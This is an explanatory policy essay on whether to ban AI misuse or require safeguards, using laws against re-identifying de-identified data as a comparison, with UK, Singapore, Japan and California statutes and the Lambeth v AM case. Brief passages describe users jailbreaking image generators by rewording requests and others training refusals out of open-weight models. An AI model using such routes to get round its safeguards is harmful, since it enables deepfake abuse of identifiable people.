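# Banning the misuse of AI or requiring safeguards in the model: what bans on re-identifying data can teach

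## What is the difference between banning misuse and requiring safeguards?

Hospitals, tax offices and phone companies hold records that researchers would like to study. Before sharing them, the holder usually de-identifies them, which means removing names and deleting or blurring other details so that nobody can readily tell whom a record describes. Somebody can sometimes still work out who a person in the shared file is by comparing it with other information, which is called re-identification. Several legislatures responded by making re-identification an offence.

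Lawmakers now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). A program that draws realistic pictures or writes fluent letters will also do so for a blackmailer or a swindler. The state can punish the swindler, require the company behind the program to make swindling harder, or do both. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses as central to policy on the most advanced systems. Supporters of regulating uses argue that it leaves developers free to experiment. Laws against re-identification already take this approach. Everyone involved knows that the technical protection is imperfect, and the law punishes people who exploit its weaknesses. The record of these laws is therefore some evidence of how well the same approach could work for AI.

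### Three kinds of law

An act ban forbids people from doing a harmful thing, whatever tool they use. For example, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a fake sexual image of another adult (a "purported intimate image") without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, the offence took effect on 6 February 2026, along with a companion offence of asking someone else to make such an image. An act ban applies to everyone, but only the person who commits the act can be punished under it, and only afterwards.

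A tool ban forbids making, supplying or possessing a tool meant for a harmful act. In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, under the heading *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use in generating purported intimate images. The test is what a reasonable person would think the thing is for, so the seller's description does not settle the matter. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), written by two ministers, explains that the government is targeting designers and suppliers, not users, and that the maximum sentence is three years in prison. It adds that the offence covers these generators even when the person pictured has consented. A tool ban thus gives up some harmless use to cut off supply. A sister provision, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, also covers possession, so a person could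 commit the offence without ever running the program.

A safeguard mandate requires whoever builds or supplies a technology to include protections against misuse, and a company can violate it without intending any harm. Arkansas passed such a law in 2025. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), the state's attorney general may sue the developer or provider of an image generator that somebody used to make a deepfake (a realistic fake) if the company had no "reasonable safeguards" in place. The law could therefore apply to the maker of a general-purpose product that customers mostly use for harmless images such as birthday cards. A tool ban usually wouldn't cover that company, because no reasonable person would think the product was for undressing people.

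### One fake image, from training to publication

People arguing about where to regulate AI usually distinguish the model, the system and the use. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, an International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) survey of American state bills, gives workable definitions. The model is the core software, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that a developer has tuned on training data until it produces text or pictures. The system is the product built around the model, including the interface, filters and other program logic. The use is what people and organisations do with the system.

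Suppose an office worker wants a fake nude picture of a colleague. Long before he has the idea, a developer trains a model on a huge collection of images. Ding and colleagues point out that even general-purpose collections have contained pornography and images that people never agreed to share. The developer then either keeps the model's weights on its own servers and gives customers access through a website, or publishes them as an "open-weight" model that anyone can download, run at home and alter. Hobbyists alter such models by training small add-on files that steer them towards a particular style, act or person, and as few as 20 photographs of someone are enough. Other people put these files on sharing sites, and businesses build models into "nudify" websites where users only have to upload a photo. The office worker copies his colleague's picture from social media, uploads it to one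 of these sites and posts the result in a group chat.

The law could step in at any of these points.

| Stage | Who would answer | What the law could do | Kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer; whoever compiled the images | Require them to take sexual images out of the training data | Safeguard mandate |
| Release | The developer | Require testing and built-in refusals; forbid the release of models made for this purpose | Safeguard mandate; tool ban |
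| Hosting | The sharing site, the nudify website, the companies that rent it servers | Forbid them to supply the tool; require them to screen what they host | Tool ban; safeguard mandate |
| Prompt | The office worker; the operator of the system he uses | Punish him for creating or requesting the image; require the operator to block it | Act ban; safeguard mandate |
| Publication | The office worker; the platform that carries the image | Punish him for sharing it; require the platform to remove it on request | Act ban, plus a duty to take down |

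American states have mostly chosen to regulate the person using the tool. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly address technology companies. One of the five, Tennessee's tool ban, would not help the colleague, because the state's courts summarise it as covering material that includes a minor.

Each stage has its own drawback. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that rules become blunter the earlier they apply, since the ability that produces a fake nude also produces art. The developer has never heard of the colleague, while the office worker knows who is in the picture and that she did not agree. A rule addressed to him can therefore be precise, but it takes effect after she has been harmed. Hosting is an attractive stage to regulate because few companies provide it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85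 nudify websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62.

A rule that applies to a system may also leave the underlying model unchanged. In January 2026, after users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised pictures with the chatbot Grok, the company restricted the chatbot on X to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still use the same image generator through Grok's website and app.

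### What safeguards are, and why nobody can guarantee them

A model-level safeguard is a protection that a developer trains into a model or runs alongside it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the usual ones in its preamble. Some change the model itself. The developer can remove harmful pictures before training so that the model has less harmful material to learn from (data cleaning), or reward the model for declining forbidden requests until it does so routinely (refusal training). Others work outside the model. A filter can check the request before the model receives it, and a classifier, a second program trained to sort content, can check the finished picture and block it. The operator can also watch accounts for signs of abuse, restrict what customers may do and act on complaints.

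All of these safeguards can fail. Ding and colleagues note that models have been able to generate child abuse imagery even after developers filtered the training data. One reason is that a model can combine things it learned separately from innocent pictures. Users also get round refusals by rewording a request until it passes, which is known as jailbreaking. Some failures come from missing information, which better engineering will not supply. A classifier can detect a naked body in a photo, but the photo doesn't show whether the woman in it consented. If the developer sets the filter strictly, it blocks medical illustrations and life drawing. If the filter is looser, the office worker gets through by calling his request a swimwear mock-up. The EU's legislators accepted that safeguards can fail. Under their preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent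 the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

De-identification has the same weakness for much the same reasons. Suppose a hospital deletes the names from its records but keeps each patient's year of birth, district and dates of admission. A man who knows his neighbour's age and the week she was away may find that only one row fits, and then read her diagnosis. The hospital could delete the dates as well, but researchers who study how long patients stay need them. The hospital also cannot know what data others will later publish that would make a match possible. It can lower the risk, but to remove it entirely it would have to share nothing of value.

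### The analogy, and where it may break

With both personal data and AI models, somebody applies an imperfect protection and releases something useful, and the law can then punish anyone who breaks the protection. But a ban on re-identification backs up a protection that somebody has already applied, since data must be de-identified before anyone can re-identify it. An AI law that punished misuse *instead of* requiring safeguards would carry the same threat of punishment but leave each developer to decide whether to protect the model.

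The comparison between re-identifying data and misusing AI may also fail if the two differ in whether the authorities can catch offenders, how much harm one offender can do, or whether anyone controls the technology after its release.

A court can punish only a defendant it can identify and reach. Curl and Rozenshtein say this is difficult with anonymous users, foreign adversaries and anyone who routes traffic through servers abroad. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people request fake sexual images and strangers make them. About 91% of the posts were anonymous. Three-quarters of the requests concerned non-celebrities, defined as anyone without a substantial public following, whether or not the requester knew them. Still, some of the makers demanded the target's name and her relationship to the requester. A victim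 may well be able to guess who requested the picture if it was a colleague or a former partner, but finding the stranger who made it is much harder. Re-identification is also hard to detect, because a person can do it on a home computer without anyone else knowing.

The size of the harm matters because a penalty can only take what the offender has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when he cannot pay for the damage and so has little to fear from a lawsuit. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when the harm is irreversible, such as physical injury or a swung election. A fake nude is partly irreversible, since the victim cannot make people forget it. But criminal courts regularly handle harms as large as one re-identified patient or one humiliated colleague. If AI helped somebody make a biological weapon, no sentence would be proportionate to the harm, and a person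 prepared to do that may not care about the sentence.

Developers keep control over some AI models after release but not others. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests, fix a filter overnight and close accounts. A hospital can do none of this with a file it has already published, so the analogy is weak for these models, where the company can prevent further offences as well as help to punish past ones. An open-weight model is much more like the published file. Cui and colleagues examined the altered models that 4chan users recommended to each other for making sexual images, and found nearly all of them on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. A developer can also train an open-weight model to refuse requests, but it cannot stop others from training those refusals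 out. For these models, a ban on the misuse itself may be one of the few options left, however poorly it works.

### Why labels mislead

Real statutes mix these kinds of law. The Digital Omnibus added what officials call a ban on nudification apps to the European Union's AI Act. The adopted text includes a tool ban, under which a company may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also includes a safeguard mandate, under which a company may not market a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without significant technical modification, if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. An act ban forbids a deployer, meaning whoever puts the system to use, from using it for the purpose of making such images. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional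 use, so the office worker at home would answer to national criminal law instead.

A law that looks like a ban on misuse can also force developers to add safeguards, even if it specifies none and legislators believed it left developers alone. ICLE found that roughly three-quarters of the state bills it examined address uses of AI rather than the design of models, but it also warned about what counts as a rule on use. A law against fraud might, for example, make AI developers jointly and severally liable for fraud that their users commit. A victim could then collect the whole loss from any one defendant, and would sue the developer because the fraudster has usually disappeared or spent the money. The developer can't make its customers honest, so it would train the model to refuse more, filter the output or withdraw the feature. Truth on the Market concludes that such a law works in practice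 as an obligation on the model, and advises states to ask whether a proposal would effectively force design changes.

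## Why did lawmakers ban re-identification, and what do the bans say?

For decades, anyone who wanted to share personal records without exposing people relied on de-identification, and legislators encouraged it. Once a hospital or company had removed the identifying details, most privacy laws no longer applied to the data. Then researchers and journalists publicly showed, several times, how easily they could put the names back. *Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2010) collects the best-known cases.

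### How trust in de-identification fell

In the mid-1990s the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees offered researchers a record of every employee's hospital visits. It had removed names, addresses and social security numbers, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. The roll and the hospital file both listed ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people in Cambridge had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent the governor's diagnoses and prescriptions to his office. She also calculated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of those three details, although a later researcher got 61% for the same year.

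In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries from 650,000 users. It had replaced each username with a number, so that researchers could still see which searches belonged together. Two *New York Times* reporters noticed that user 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people called Arnold, and soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who lived there. That October, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by nearly half a million customers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas showed that someone who knew six films a customer had rated, and the dates to within two weeks, could pick out that customer's record 99% of the time.

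AOL and Netflix had done little more than remove the obvious identifiers, but even careful de-identification leaves some risk. The American health privacy rule lists 17 kinds of detail to remove or generalise, and the holder may then publish the data freely. Sweeney told a federal advisory committee that an outsider with voter records could still re-identify 0.04% of the people in such data. In *The Deidentification Dilemma* (2010), the privacy consultant Robert Gellman points out that this comes to 400 people in a file of a million, and argues that other public and commercial records would raise the figure.

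Ohm concluded that no data set can be both useful and perfectly anonymous, and that laws exempting anonymised data were therefore based on a mistake. He considered banning re-identification, which some privacy advocates had wanted since at least 2000, but predicted that a general ban would fail because nobody could enforce it. If Amazon gave a marketing firm its anonymised sales records, it would have no way to find out whether the firm had broken a promise not to re-identify anyone on its own computers. Ohm doubted that heavier penalties, private lawsuits or compulsory audit logs would help much. He was more hopeful about a narrow ban that applied only to trusted recipients of particular databases. Medical researchers, for example, could receive fuller data than before in exchange for accepting new controls, with "possibly even criminal punishment" for re-identifying patients.

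Phillips, Dove and Knoppers (2017) write that this suggestion may be the earliest published call for criminal penalties. Their critical survey of the proposals that followed, *Criminal Prohibition of Wrongful Re‑identification*, found supporters on both sides of the usual privacy debate. Privacy advocates wanted a sanction against people who exploit weak de-identification, while promoters of large-scale medical research wanted an answer to privacy objections so that data holders would release more data. A criminal offence seemed to give both groups what they wanted with few drawbacks. Australia's government cited the benefits of data for research and policy as its reason for a 2016 bill to create such an offence, which never became law.

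Lawmakers had little evidence of actual harm and were acting mostly on security researchers' demonstrations. Phillips and colleagues report that the publicised attacks on research data appeared to come only from security researchers looking for flaws. Criminals preferred to steal clinical records that still had names on them. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed.

### Whom should a ban bind?

In the earlier example, a man recognises his neighbour in a hospital's de-identified file and reads her diagnosis. Whether he has committed a crime depends on which proposal the legislature adopts.

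Gellman's model bill would bind only people who receive data under a contract that expressly invokes it, or whom another law brings under it. Gellman compared this to arbitration, where the state enforces an agreement but lets people choose whether to make one. He thought a compulsory scheme impractical because no definition could cover every transfer of data. A recipient bound by the bill who wilfully re-identified somebody, or tried to, would commit a felony, and a more serious one if they acted for profit or out of malice. The bill leaves the fines and prison terms blank.

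Gellman's contract bans re-identification and also requires the recipient to maintain reasonable physical, administrative and technical safeguards, report breaches, and pass data on only to somebody who accepts the same terms. The patient can sue either party if its carelessness led to her re-identification, with damages of at least $1,000. Under ordinary contract law she often cannot sue, because she never signed the agreement between the hospital and the researcher. If the hospital shares data for research with a reputable recipient, however, patients can sue it for the resulting damage only in cases of gross negligence. Ten years later, in *A modest proposal to advance privacy legislation*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Gellman wrote that the idea had attracted almost no attention.

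In 2011 the law professor Jane Yakowitz proposed a ban that would apply to everyone, whether or not they had signed a contract. As Phillips and colleagues describe it, her offence would require a wilful disclosure. Someone who recognised a neighbour in a data set would commit it only by telling another person the neighbour's identity together with information that was not public. Yakowitz chose this requirement to protect researchers, who could then re-identify people in a data set and publish their findings as long as they named nobody. Phillips and colleagues identify a gap: a malicious person could publish instructions for re-identifying the whole data set without naming anyone, which might do more damage than a single disclosure. But a ban on publishing such instructions would apply directly to the researchers Yakowitz wanted to protect.

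Yakowitz also proposed immunity from most privacy claims for organisations that followed a few simple rules, such as deleting names and making sure that no combination of common details fitted fewer than about five people. Of the proposals, hers comes closest to replacing safeguards with punishment, since it would set a lower technical standard than existing American law and rely on the criminal penalty for the rest of the protection. But she kept a minimum safeguard, and the penalty would cover only data whose holder had met it.

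In Britain the proposal for a ban came from an official review. The National Health Service had planned to combine family doctors' data with hospital records under a programme called care.data, but paused it in February 2014 after doctors and patient groups protested. The health secretary then asked Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, for new security standards and a clearer way for patients to opt out. Her *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) describes itself as a report about trust. Members of the public told her team that the health service should use anonymised information wherever possible, so people had to be able to believe the promise of anonymity.

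Caldicott recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for negligent as well as deliberate re-identification. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on medical ethics, noted that it had recommended much the same in February 2015. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the offence could cover a hospital analyst who joins two tables without checking whether the result reveals patients' identities. Phillips and colleagues object that criminal law ordinarily requires a guilty mind, and that such a broad offence would threaten people whose job is to test anonymisation.

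The UK government consulted the public on the recommendation, including the part on negligence. In its formal response of 12 July 2017, according to the health-policy digest CCG Alert (2017), the government still promised severe penalties for "negligent or deliberate" re-identification. Less than four weeks later, in its plans for a new data protection bill, it mentioned only people who act intentionally or recklessly. Parliament enacted a version close to the later plan.

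### The British offence, element by element

If prosecutors charged the same man under section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018, they would first have to show that the hospital's file was "de-identified" personal data. Data is de-identified if somebody has processed it so that nobody could attribute it to a specific person "without more", meaning without additional information. The neighbour's row meets this definition because it identifies her only to a reader who already knows something about her.

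This threshold is low because section 171 sets no minimum quality for the hospital's de-identification. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, gives redaction as an example of de-identification. The offence can therefore protect a document with a few names blacked out as well as a file that statisticians have worked on for months.

Next, the man must have re-identified the data, which means taking steps that leave it no longer de-identified. He need not have told anyone, profited from it or harmed his neighbour. Under Yakowitz's proposal, he would still be innocent at this point.

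The person must also have acted knowingly or recklessly. In English criminal law, a reckless person sees a risk and unreasonably takes it. Someone who sets out to find a neighbour in the data acts knowingly. A hospital analyst who joins two tables without noticing the risk acts neither knowingly nor recklessly, and so would not have been guilty of the offence Caldicott recommended.

Finally, he must have lacked the consent of the controller responsible for de-identifying the data. A controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, in this case the hospital. The neighbour's consent matters only as a defence.

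Section 171 contains a second offence for people who handle re-identified data. If the man sells the diagnosis to a website, the website's owner commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly processing it without the hospital's consent, provided the re-identification was itself criminal. A buyer who reasonably believed the processing was lawful has a defence. Without this offence, a company could leave the matching to someone else and use the names with much less risk.

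The defences to re-identification are wide, but the defendant has to prove them. He can show that the re-identification was necessary to prevent, investigate or detect crime, that a law or court order authorised it, or that the public interest justified it in the circumstances. He can also show that he reasonably believed the data were about himself, or that the patient or the hospital had agreed, or would have agreed had they known. A journalist, academic, artist or writer who intends to publish needs only a reasonable belief that the public interest justified the act, even if a court later disagrees. A further defence covers people who test whether de-identification works, if they meet the conditions in the following section.

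Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the only penalty for re-identification is a fine, which has no fixed upper limit in England and Wales. The CPS says the police have no power of arrest under the Act. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, and the Director of Public Prosecutions can bring cases in England and Wales. Anyone else, including a private citizen, needs the Director's consent. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who agreed to it, or whose neglect allowed it, are also guilty. As enacted, the Act lets courts order the destruction of material after a conviction for unlawfully obtaining personal data, but not after one for re-identification.

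### Singapore, Japan and California

Singapore's offence resembles the British one but carries a harsher penalty. The *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020* introduced it as section 48F, with effect from February 2021. It applies to an individual who takes "any action" to re-identify a person in anonymised information held by an organisation or public agency. The individual must know that the holder has not authorised this, or be reckless about it. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$5,000, two years in prison, or both. Unlike the British offence, it does not cover companies. Parallel offences in other statutes cover Singapore's civil servants and central bank staff.

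The Singaporean defences are narrower than the British ones. An accused person can show that the identity was publicly available, that a law or court allowed the act, or that he reasonably believed he had a legal right to do it. He can also show that he reasonably believed he was acting for a purpose on an official list, but only if he told the regulator or the holder as soon as practicable. Unlike the British law, section 48F has no defences for journalism or the general public interest, though regulations may add defences.

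The duty to report re-identification addresses a problem that Phillips and colleagues raise about criminal bans in general. Data protection laws increasingly require organisations to report breaches. If re-identification is a crime, an organisation that reports having done it gives evidence against itself, and in some countries the right not to incriminate oneself may then block the prosecution. Singapore makes the report part of a defence, so a person with an approved purpose benefits from coming forward.

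Japan's ban comes from a 2015 amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, in force from 2017. The amendment created a category called anonymously processed information, which companies may share without each person's consent. A company that produces it must follow the regulator's processing standards, protect the details it removed, and publish the kinds of information the data contain. Neither that company nor a business that receives the data may match them with other information to identify someone. Recipients also may not try to obtain the removed details or the processing method. If a business breaks the rule, the regulator can recommend that it stop and then order it to, and only defying the order is a crime. The rule applies to businesses, so it largely leaves out private individuals.

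California's legislature passed its ban in 2020 as part of a law on patient data, Assembly Bill 713. It forbids any business "or other person" to re-identify, or try to re-identify, patient information de-identified under the federal health rule. The exceptions include medical treatment, public health work, research under the federal rules on human subjects, and testing under a contract with the data's holder. Since January 2021, contracts to sell or license such data have had to mention the ban and forbid the buyer to pass the data to anyone who has not accepted equal or stricter terms. These terms resemble Gellman's chain of agreements, except that the parties cannot opt out.

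California's general privacy law uses contracts differently, as part of its definition of de-identified data. A company may treat consumer data as de-identified, and so avoid most of the law's requirements, only if it takes reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly promises not to attempt it, and binds recipients by contract.

| Law | Whom it binds | Mental element | Main defences or exceptions | Penalty |
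|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 171 | Any person, including companies | Knowing or reckless | Crime prevention, legal authority, public interest, reasonable belief in consent, journalism and scholarship, testing | Fine only |
| Singapore, section 48F | Individuals | Knowing or reckless about the lack of authorisation | Public identity, legal authority, belief in a legal right, listed purposes with prompt notice | Up to S$5,000, two years in prison, or both |
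| Japan, 2015 amendment | Businesses that produce or receive the data | Matching done in order to identify someone | No list like the British one | Regulator's order first; criminal penalty for defying it |
| California, Assembly Bill 713 | Any business or other person | None stated for the basic ban | Treatment, public health, regulated research, contracted testing, legal requirement | Civil penalty for each violation |

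### Bans beside duties, and the *Breyer* problem

Each of these four jurisdictions combines an act ban with safeguard mandates. They threaten to punish people who re-identify data, but they also impose duties on data holders.

Singapore shows the balance most clearly, because the 2020 Act that created the offence also restated the holder's duty to make "reasonable security arrangements" for personal data. Under that Act, an organisation that breached the duty, even through negligence, faced a financial penalty of up to S$1 million. A person who re-identifies somebody can be imprisoned, but the fine cannot exceed S$5,000, and negligence is not enough for a conviction. In Britain, de-identified data within section 171 are still personal data, so a hospital that holds them must still protect them under general data protection law. Caldicott's review likewise proposed new security standards for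 every organisation that handles health and care information, alongside tougher sanctions.

Because of this overlap, Phillips and colleagues asked what a separate offence adds. If the hospital's de-identification was too weak to count in law, its file is still personal data, and a stranger who identifies a patient is already misusing it. If the de-identification was adequate and someone defeats it anyway, that person has collected personal data without permission. Ordinary data protection law should cover both cases, but an explicit offence gives clearer notice. An offence can also apply to people who never signed a contract with the holder, which matters once a file is public.

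A ban can nevertheless weaken the duties that accompany it, because of how the law decides which data to protect. In the leading case, Patrick Breyer sued the German government for storing the internet protocol (IP) addresses of people who visited its websites. An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet. Breyer's was "dynamic": his provider assigned a new one from time to time, so the government could not link it to him without the provider's records. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether the address was still personal data when the government held it.

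European law at the time treated people as identifiable if the controller or anybody else had means "likely reasonably to be used" to identify them. As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016) explained, the Court held that means do not meet this test if identification would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or if the law prohibits it. On that reasoning, a legal prohibition can help to turn personal data into anonymous data, which is not subject to data protection duties, even if the file has not changed.

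German law barred internet providers from simply handing over a customer's identity, but that prohibition did not decide the case. Lexgo's *Dynamic IP addresses deemed personal data*, a legal news report, notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union saw exceptions, for instance after a cyberattack. The Court's press release on the judgment (2016) states that the address is personal data if the website's operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information. Breyer's address therefore remained protected because there was a legal way to learn his name.

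The Court had a practical reason for taking legal prohibitions into account. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had warned that reading "any other person" literally would be too strict. If every conceivable crime counted as a likely means of identification, almost no data about people would be anonymous, and data holders would gain little by de-identifying it.

Phillips and colleagues reply that an illegal activity can still be common. They find it troubling to call data anonymous because of a ban when nobody has shown that people obey it. In the hospital example, the man next door can find his neighbour in the file in ten minutes with facts he already knows, and nobody is likely to catch him. If the hospital could use the Court's reasoning to argue that his search is illegal and therefore not reasonably likely, it might publish the file as anonymous data, with no further duty to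 secure it or to limit who receives it. The neighbour would lose safeguards that can prevent the search and would have to rely on the threat of punishment, which works only if somebody discovers the offence.

Read literally, the reasoning would also undermine the British offence. Section 171 protects only personal data, so if the ban helped to make a file anonymous, it would no longer apply to that file.

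## Has anyone been punished for re-identifying data?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, decided in 2020 to prosecute a man under section 171. He had uncovered his sister's name in a file that his local council sent him. There seems to be no public report of how that prosecution ended, or of any conviction for re-identification in Britain, Singapore or Japan.

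### The father and the council file

In January 2018 a woman emailed the children's services department of Lambeth, a London borough, about her 18-month-old niece. She wrote that the girl was very underweight and could not walk or stand, and asked the council not to reveal her name to her brother, the girl's father. The courts later called her HJ and him AM. The council contacted the parents, AM declined to engage, and the council soon closed the case. AM then asked for a copy of the file, as data protection law entitles people to do.

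The council sent him an electronic copy that November, after redacting the details that would identify HJ. The redaction hid the words on the page but left them in the file. According to the High Court's judgment in *London Borough of Lambeth v AM (Judgment No. 2)* (2021), AM copied the text into Word, and the hidden words appeared. He had suspected that a health visitor had reported him, but now learned that it was his sister.

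At first AM kept this from the council. In December he sent it a letter suggesting that he thought an official body had made the report, hoping to trick the council into naming HJ. On 1 February 2019 he wrote to HJ, threatening to sue her for at least £100,000. He offered to settle for £55,000 if she also retracted her report, paid his legal costs and agreed to stay a kilometre away from his home. HJ forwarded the letter to the council and asked it to find out how AM had obtained an unredacted file. The council did not realise until then that its redactions had failed.

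The council sued AM for breach of confidence, and on 26 February a judge temporarily barred him from using or disclosing the information. The council also told the ICO, which decided in April to charge AM with the two section 171 offences of re-identifying the data and processing them afterwards. The prosecution became public when a High Court judge mentioned that decision in a May 2020 judgment on a side dispute about documents.

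In the civil case, AM argued that exposing his sister was in the public interest because she had lied out of malice after a family quarrel. Mr Justice Pepperall rejected this. He found that HJ had acted out of love and concern, and that health records supported her worries about the girl's weight and walking. Even if she had acted out of malice, he would have had to weigh that against the public interest in protecting people who report concerns about children. In February 2021 he ruled that AM had breached confidence by removing the redactions, keeping the unredacted copy and using it to threaten his sister. The council was entitled to a permanent injunction.

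Jon Baines, who writes the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, noticed that the 2021 judgment contained nothing further about the prosecution. The civil ruling does not settle what a criminal court would have decided, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the council only had to show that its case was more likely true than not.

AM was also an unexpected defendant. In *High Court*, an earlier post on Information Rights and Wrongs, Baines recalled that Parliament had seemed worried about hackers and fraudsters identifying people in large datasets. The council had sent AM a single file about his own family. Baines added that public bodies quite often release badly redacted documents, and that someone who uncovers a name out of idle curiosity might not have a public interest defence.

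The civil claim is what protected HJ. It relied on the law of confidence, which judges had developed decades before section 171 existed, and it produced an injunction within two weeks of the council's first warning letter to AM. The ICO took another 14 months to decide on a prosecution, and a conviction could have led only to a fine. But the civil claim came too late to keep HJ's secret, and AM told the court that his relatives were "dead to me". If the council had deleted her name from the file instead of covering it, AM could not have recovered it by copying and pasting. The ICO found that the council had answered AM's request late, but it is unclear whether the ICO took any action over the faulty redaction.

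### What the enforcement figures show

The ICO has released more information about a related offence. Section 170 of the same Act forbids people to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data. A common example is an employee taking a client list to a new job.

In a reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2023) counted 1,048 reports of unlawful obtaining since June 2018. Its criminal investigators had taken up 92 of them, and 25 of those investigations had no recorded outcome yet. The ICO took no further action in 48 cases and issued a caution, a formal warning to someone who admits the offence, in 13. It prosecuted six people, or about one for every 175 reports. Five were convicted and one was acquitted.

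A follow-up reply from the ICO (2023) lists the penalties. The largest fine was £5,000, and the court also confiscated the defendant's mobile phones. Another defendant had to pay £250 to each of 12 people. The lightest sentence was an order to pay costs and a six-month conditional discharge, which means no punishment unless the person offends again. The ICO dropped cases for reasons including weak evidence, another agency's involvement and data holders who did not support a prosecution.

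These totals exclude re-identification, so they would not include AM even if a court had convicted him. A third reply, from the ICO (2023), covers 14 incidents that five police forces, including London's Metropolitan Police, referred to it between May 2018 and September 2023. The referrals were made under ten sections of the Act, including section 171. The ICO formally investigated one incident and prosecuted none. It did not break the incidents down by section, so possibly none involved re-identification.

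Enforcement seems to have become rarer more recently. Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, reports in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* that the ICO's criminal prosecutions fell from five to four in a year and its cautions from seven to three. Investigations under the UK's general data protection regulation, which mostly concern organisations, fell from 285 to 43. Erdos mainly blames the ICO's internal culture and does not think a lack of money explains the record, since the office has about 1,000 staff.

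Even these small numbers are unreliable. Erdos, in *Does the Information Commissioner Empower You through Information and Action?*, found that the ICO's annual report for 2023–24 gave five prosecutions and five cautions, but its reply to his information request gave four prosecutions and two cautions. The next annual report implied a third figure for cautions, seven. Erdos also found no systematic list of prosecutions on the ICO's website, so a conviction under section 171 could have escaped public notice. The ICO released some statistics on criminal enforcement in October 2025 (ICO, *IC-429900-P2Z8*, 2025). The following month it refused a request for eight years of figures on its prosecutions in magistrates' courts (ICO, *IC-442379-H4P8*, 2025).

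A long wait for a first conviction would not be unusual. Section 173 of the Act makes it a crime to hide or destroy data that somebody has a right to see. Clyde & Co's *Criminal Liability for Obstructing Data Subject Access Requests* (2025) describes what appears to be the first successful prosecution under that section, seven years after Parliament passed the Act. The case concerned a care home's records, and the defendant had to pay a £1,100 fine and £5,440 in costs.

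Other countries offer little more evidence. Singapore's offence has applied since February 2021, apparently without a reported prosecution. In Japan, a company generally faces criminal penalties only if it disobeys the regulator's order, according to PwC's *Data Protection Laws*, a guide for businesses. If companies stop when ordered to, there will be no prosecutions, however often they break the rule. The closest reported action is a warning about the use of anonymised medical data, which did not concern re-identification. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the regulator urged municipalities to specify the purposes for which they supply such data and warned private data companies against uses that could put the municipalities in breach of the law.

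### Why re-identification is hard to detect

Many data offences leave evidence with the victim. If a clerk emails a customer list to her private account, her employer's mail server keeps a record. In its guidance on possible criminal cases, the ICO tells staff to ask about witnesses and electronic audit trails.

Re-identification usually happens on a computer that the data holder cannot monitor. A man looking for his neighbour in a hospital's de-identified file, for example, can download the file and search for her year of birth and dates of admission on his own laptop. The hospital may have a record of his download, but hundreds of honest researchers may have downloaded the same file. If he got a copy from a friend, the hospital has no record that he has it.

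His neighbour probably won't notice either. She has nothing to notice unless he tells someone, and even if he gossips about her diagnosis, she may suspect her doctor or a relative before she thinks of a research file she has never heard of.

No one has the job of checking for re-identification, either. Phillips and colleagues discuss a proposal by the law professor Jorge Contreras to punish the re-identification of genetic data. Contreras himself doubted that research ethics committees could act as objective watchdogs. He also wrote that no government body monitored such conduct, and that one was unlikely to appear in the foreseeable future.

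The ICO relies heavily on reports from data holders. Its trainers tell staff that section 171 cases are "less common" than section 170 cases and that staff may never come across one. Their example of a section 171 case is a person who removes redactions to find out who is in a document, as AM did. If the data holder cannot identify the person responsible, the ICO cannot act. Even when it has a suspect, its investigators choose cases based on the evidence, the likely harm and the ICO's limited resources.

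Reporting can also be uncomfortable for the data holder. When the ICO's investigators decline a case, other staff assess whether the organisation had protected the data properly. A hospital that reports a re-identified patient therefore risks being questioned about how well it de-identified its data, although data protection law may require it to report anyway.

Victims had no obvious way to report the offence. Baines wrote in *Why is the ICO so quiet about prosecutions?* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2025) that he could find nothing on the ICO's website for people who wanted to report a data offence. The pages for the public were written for complaints about an organisation's compliance with the law, but in many data offences the organisation is itself a victim.

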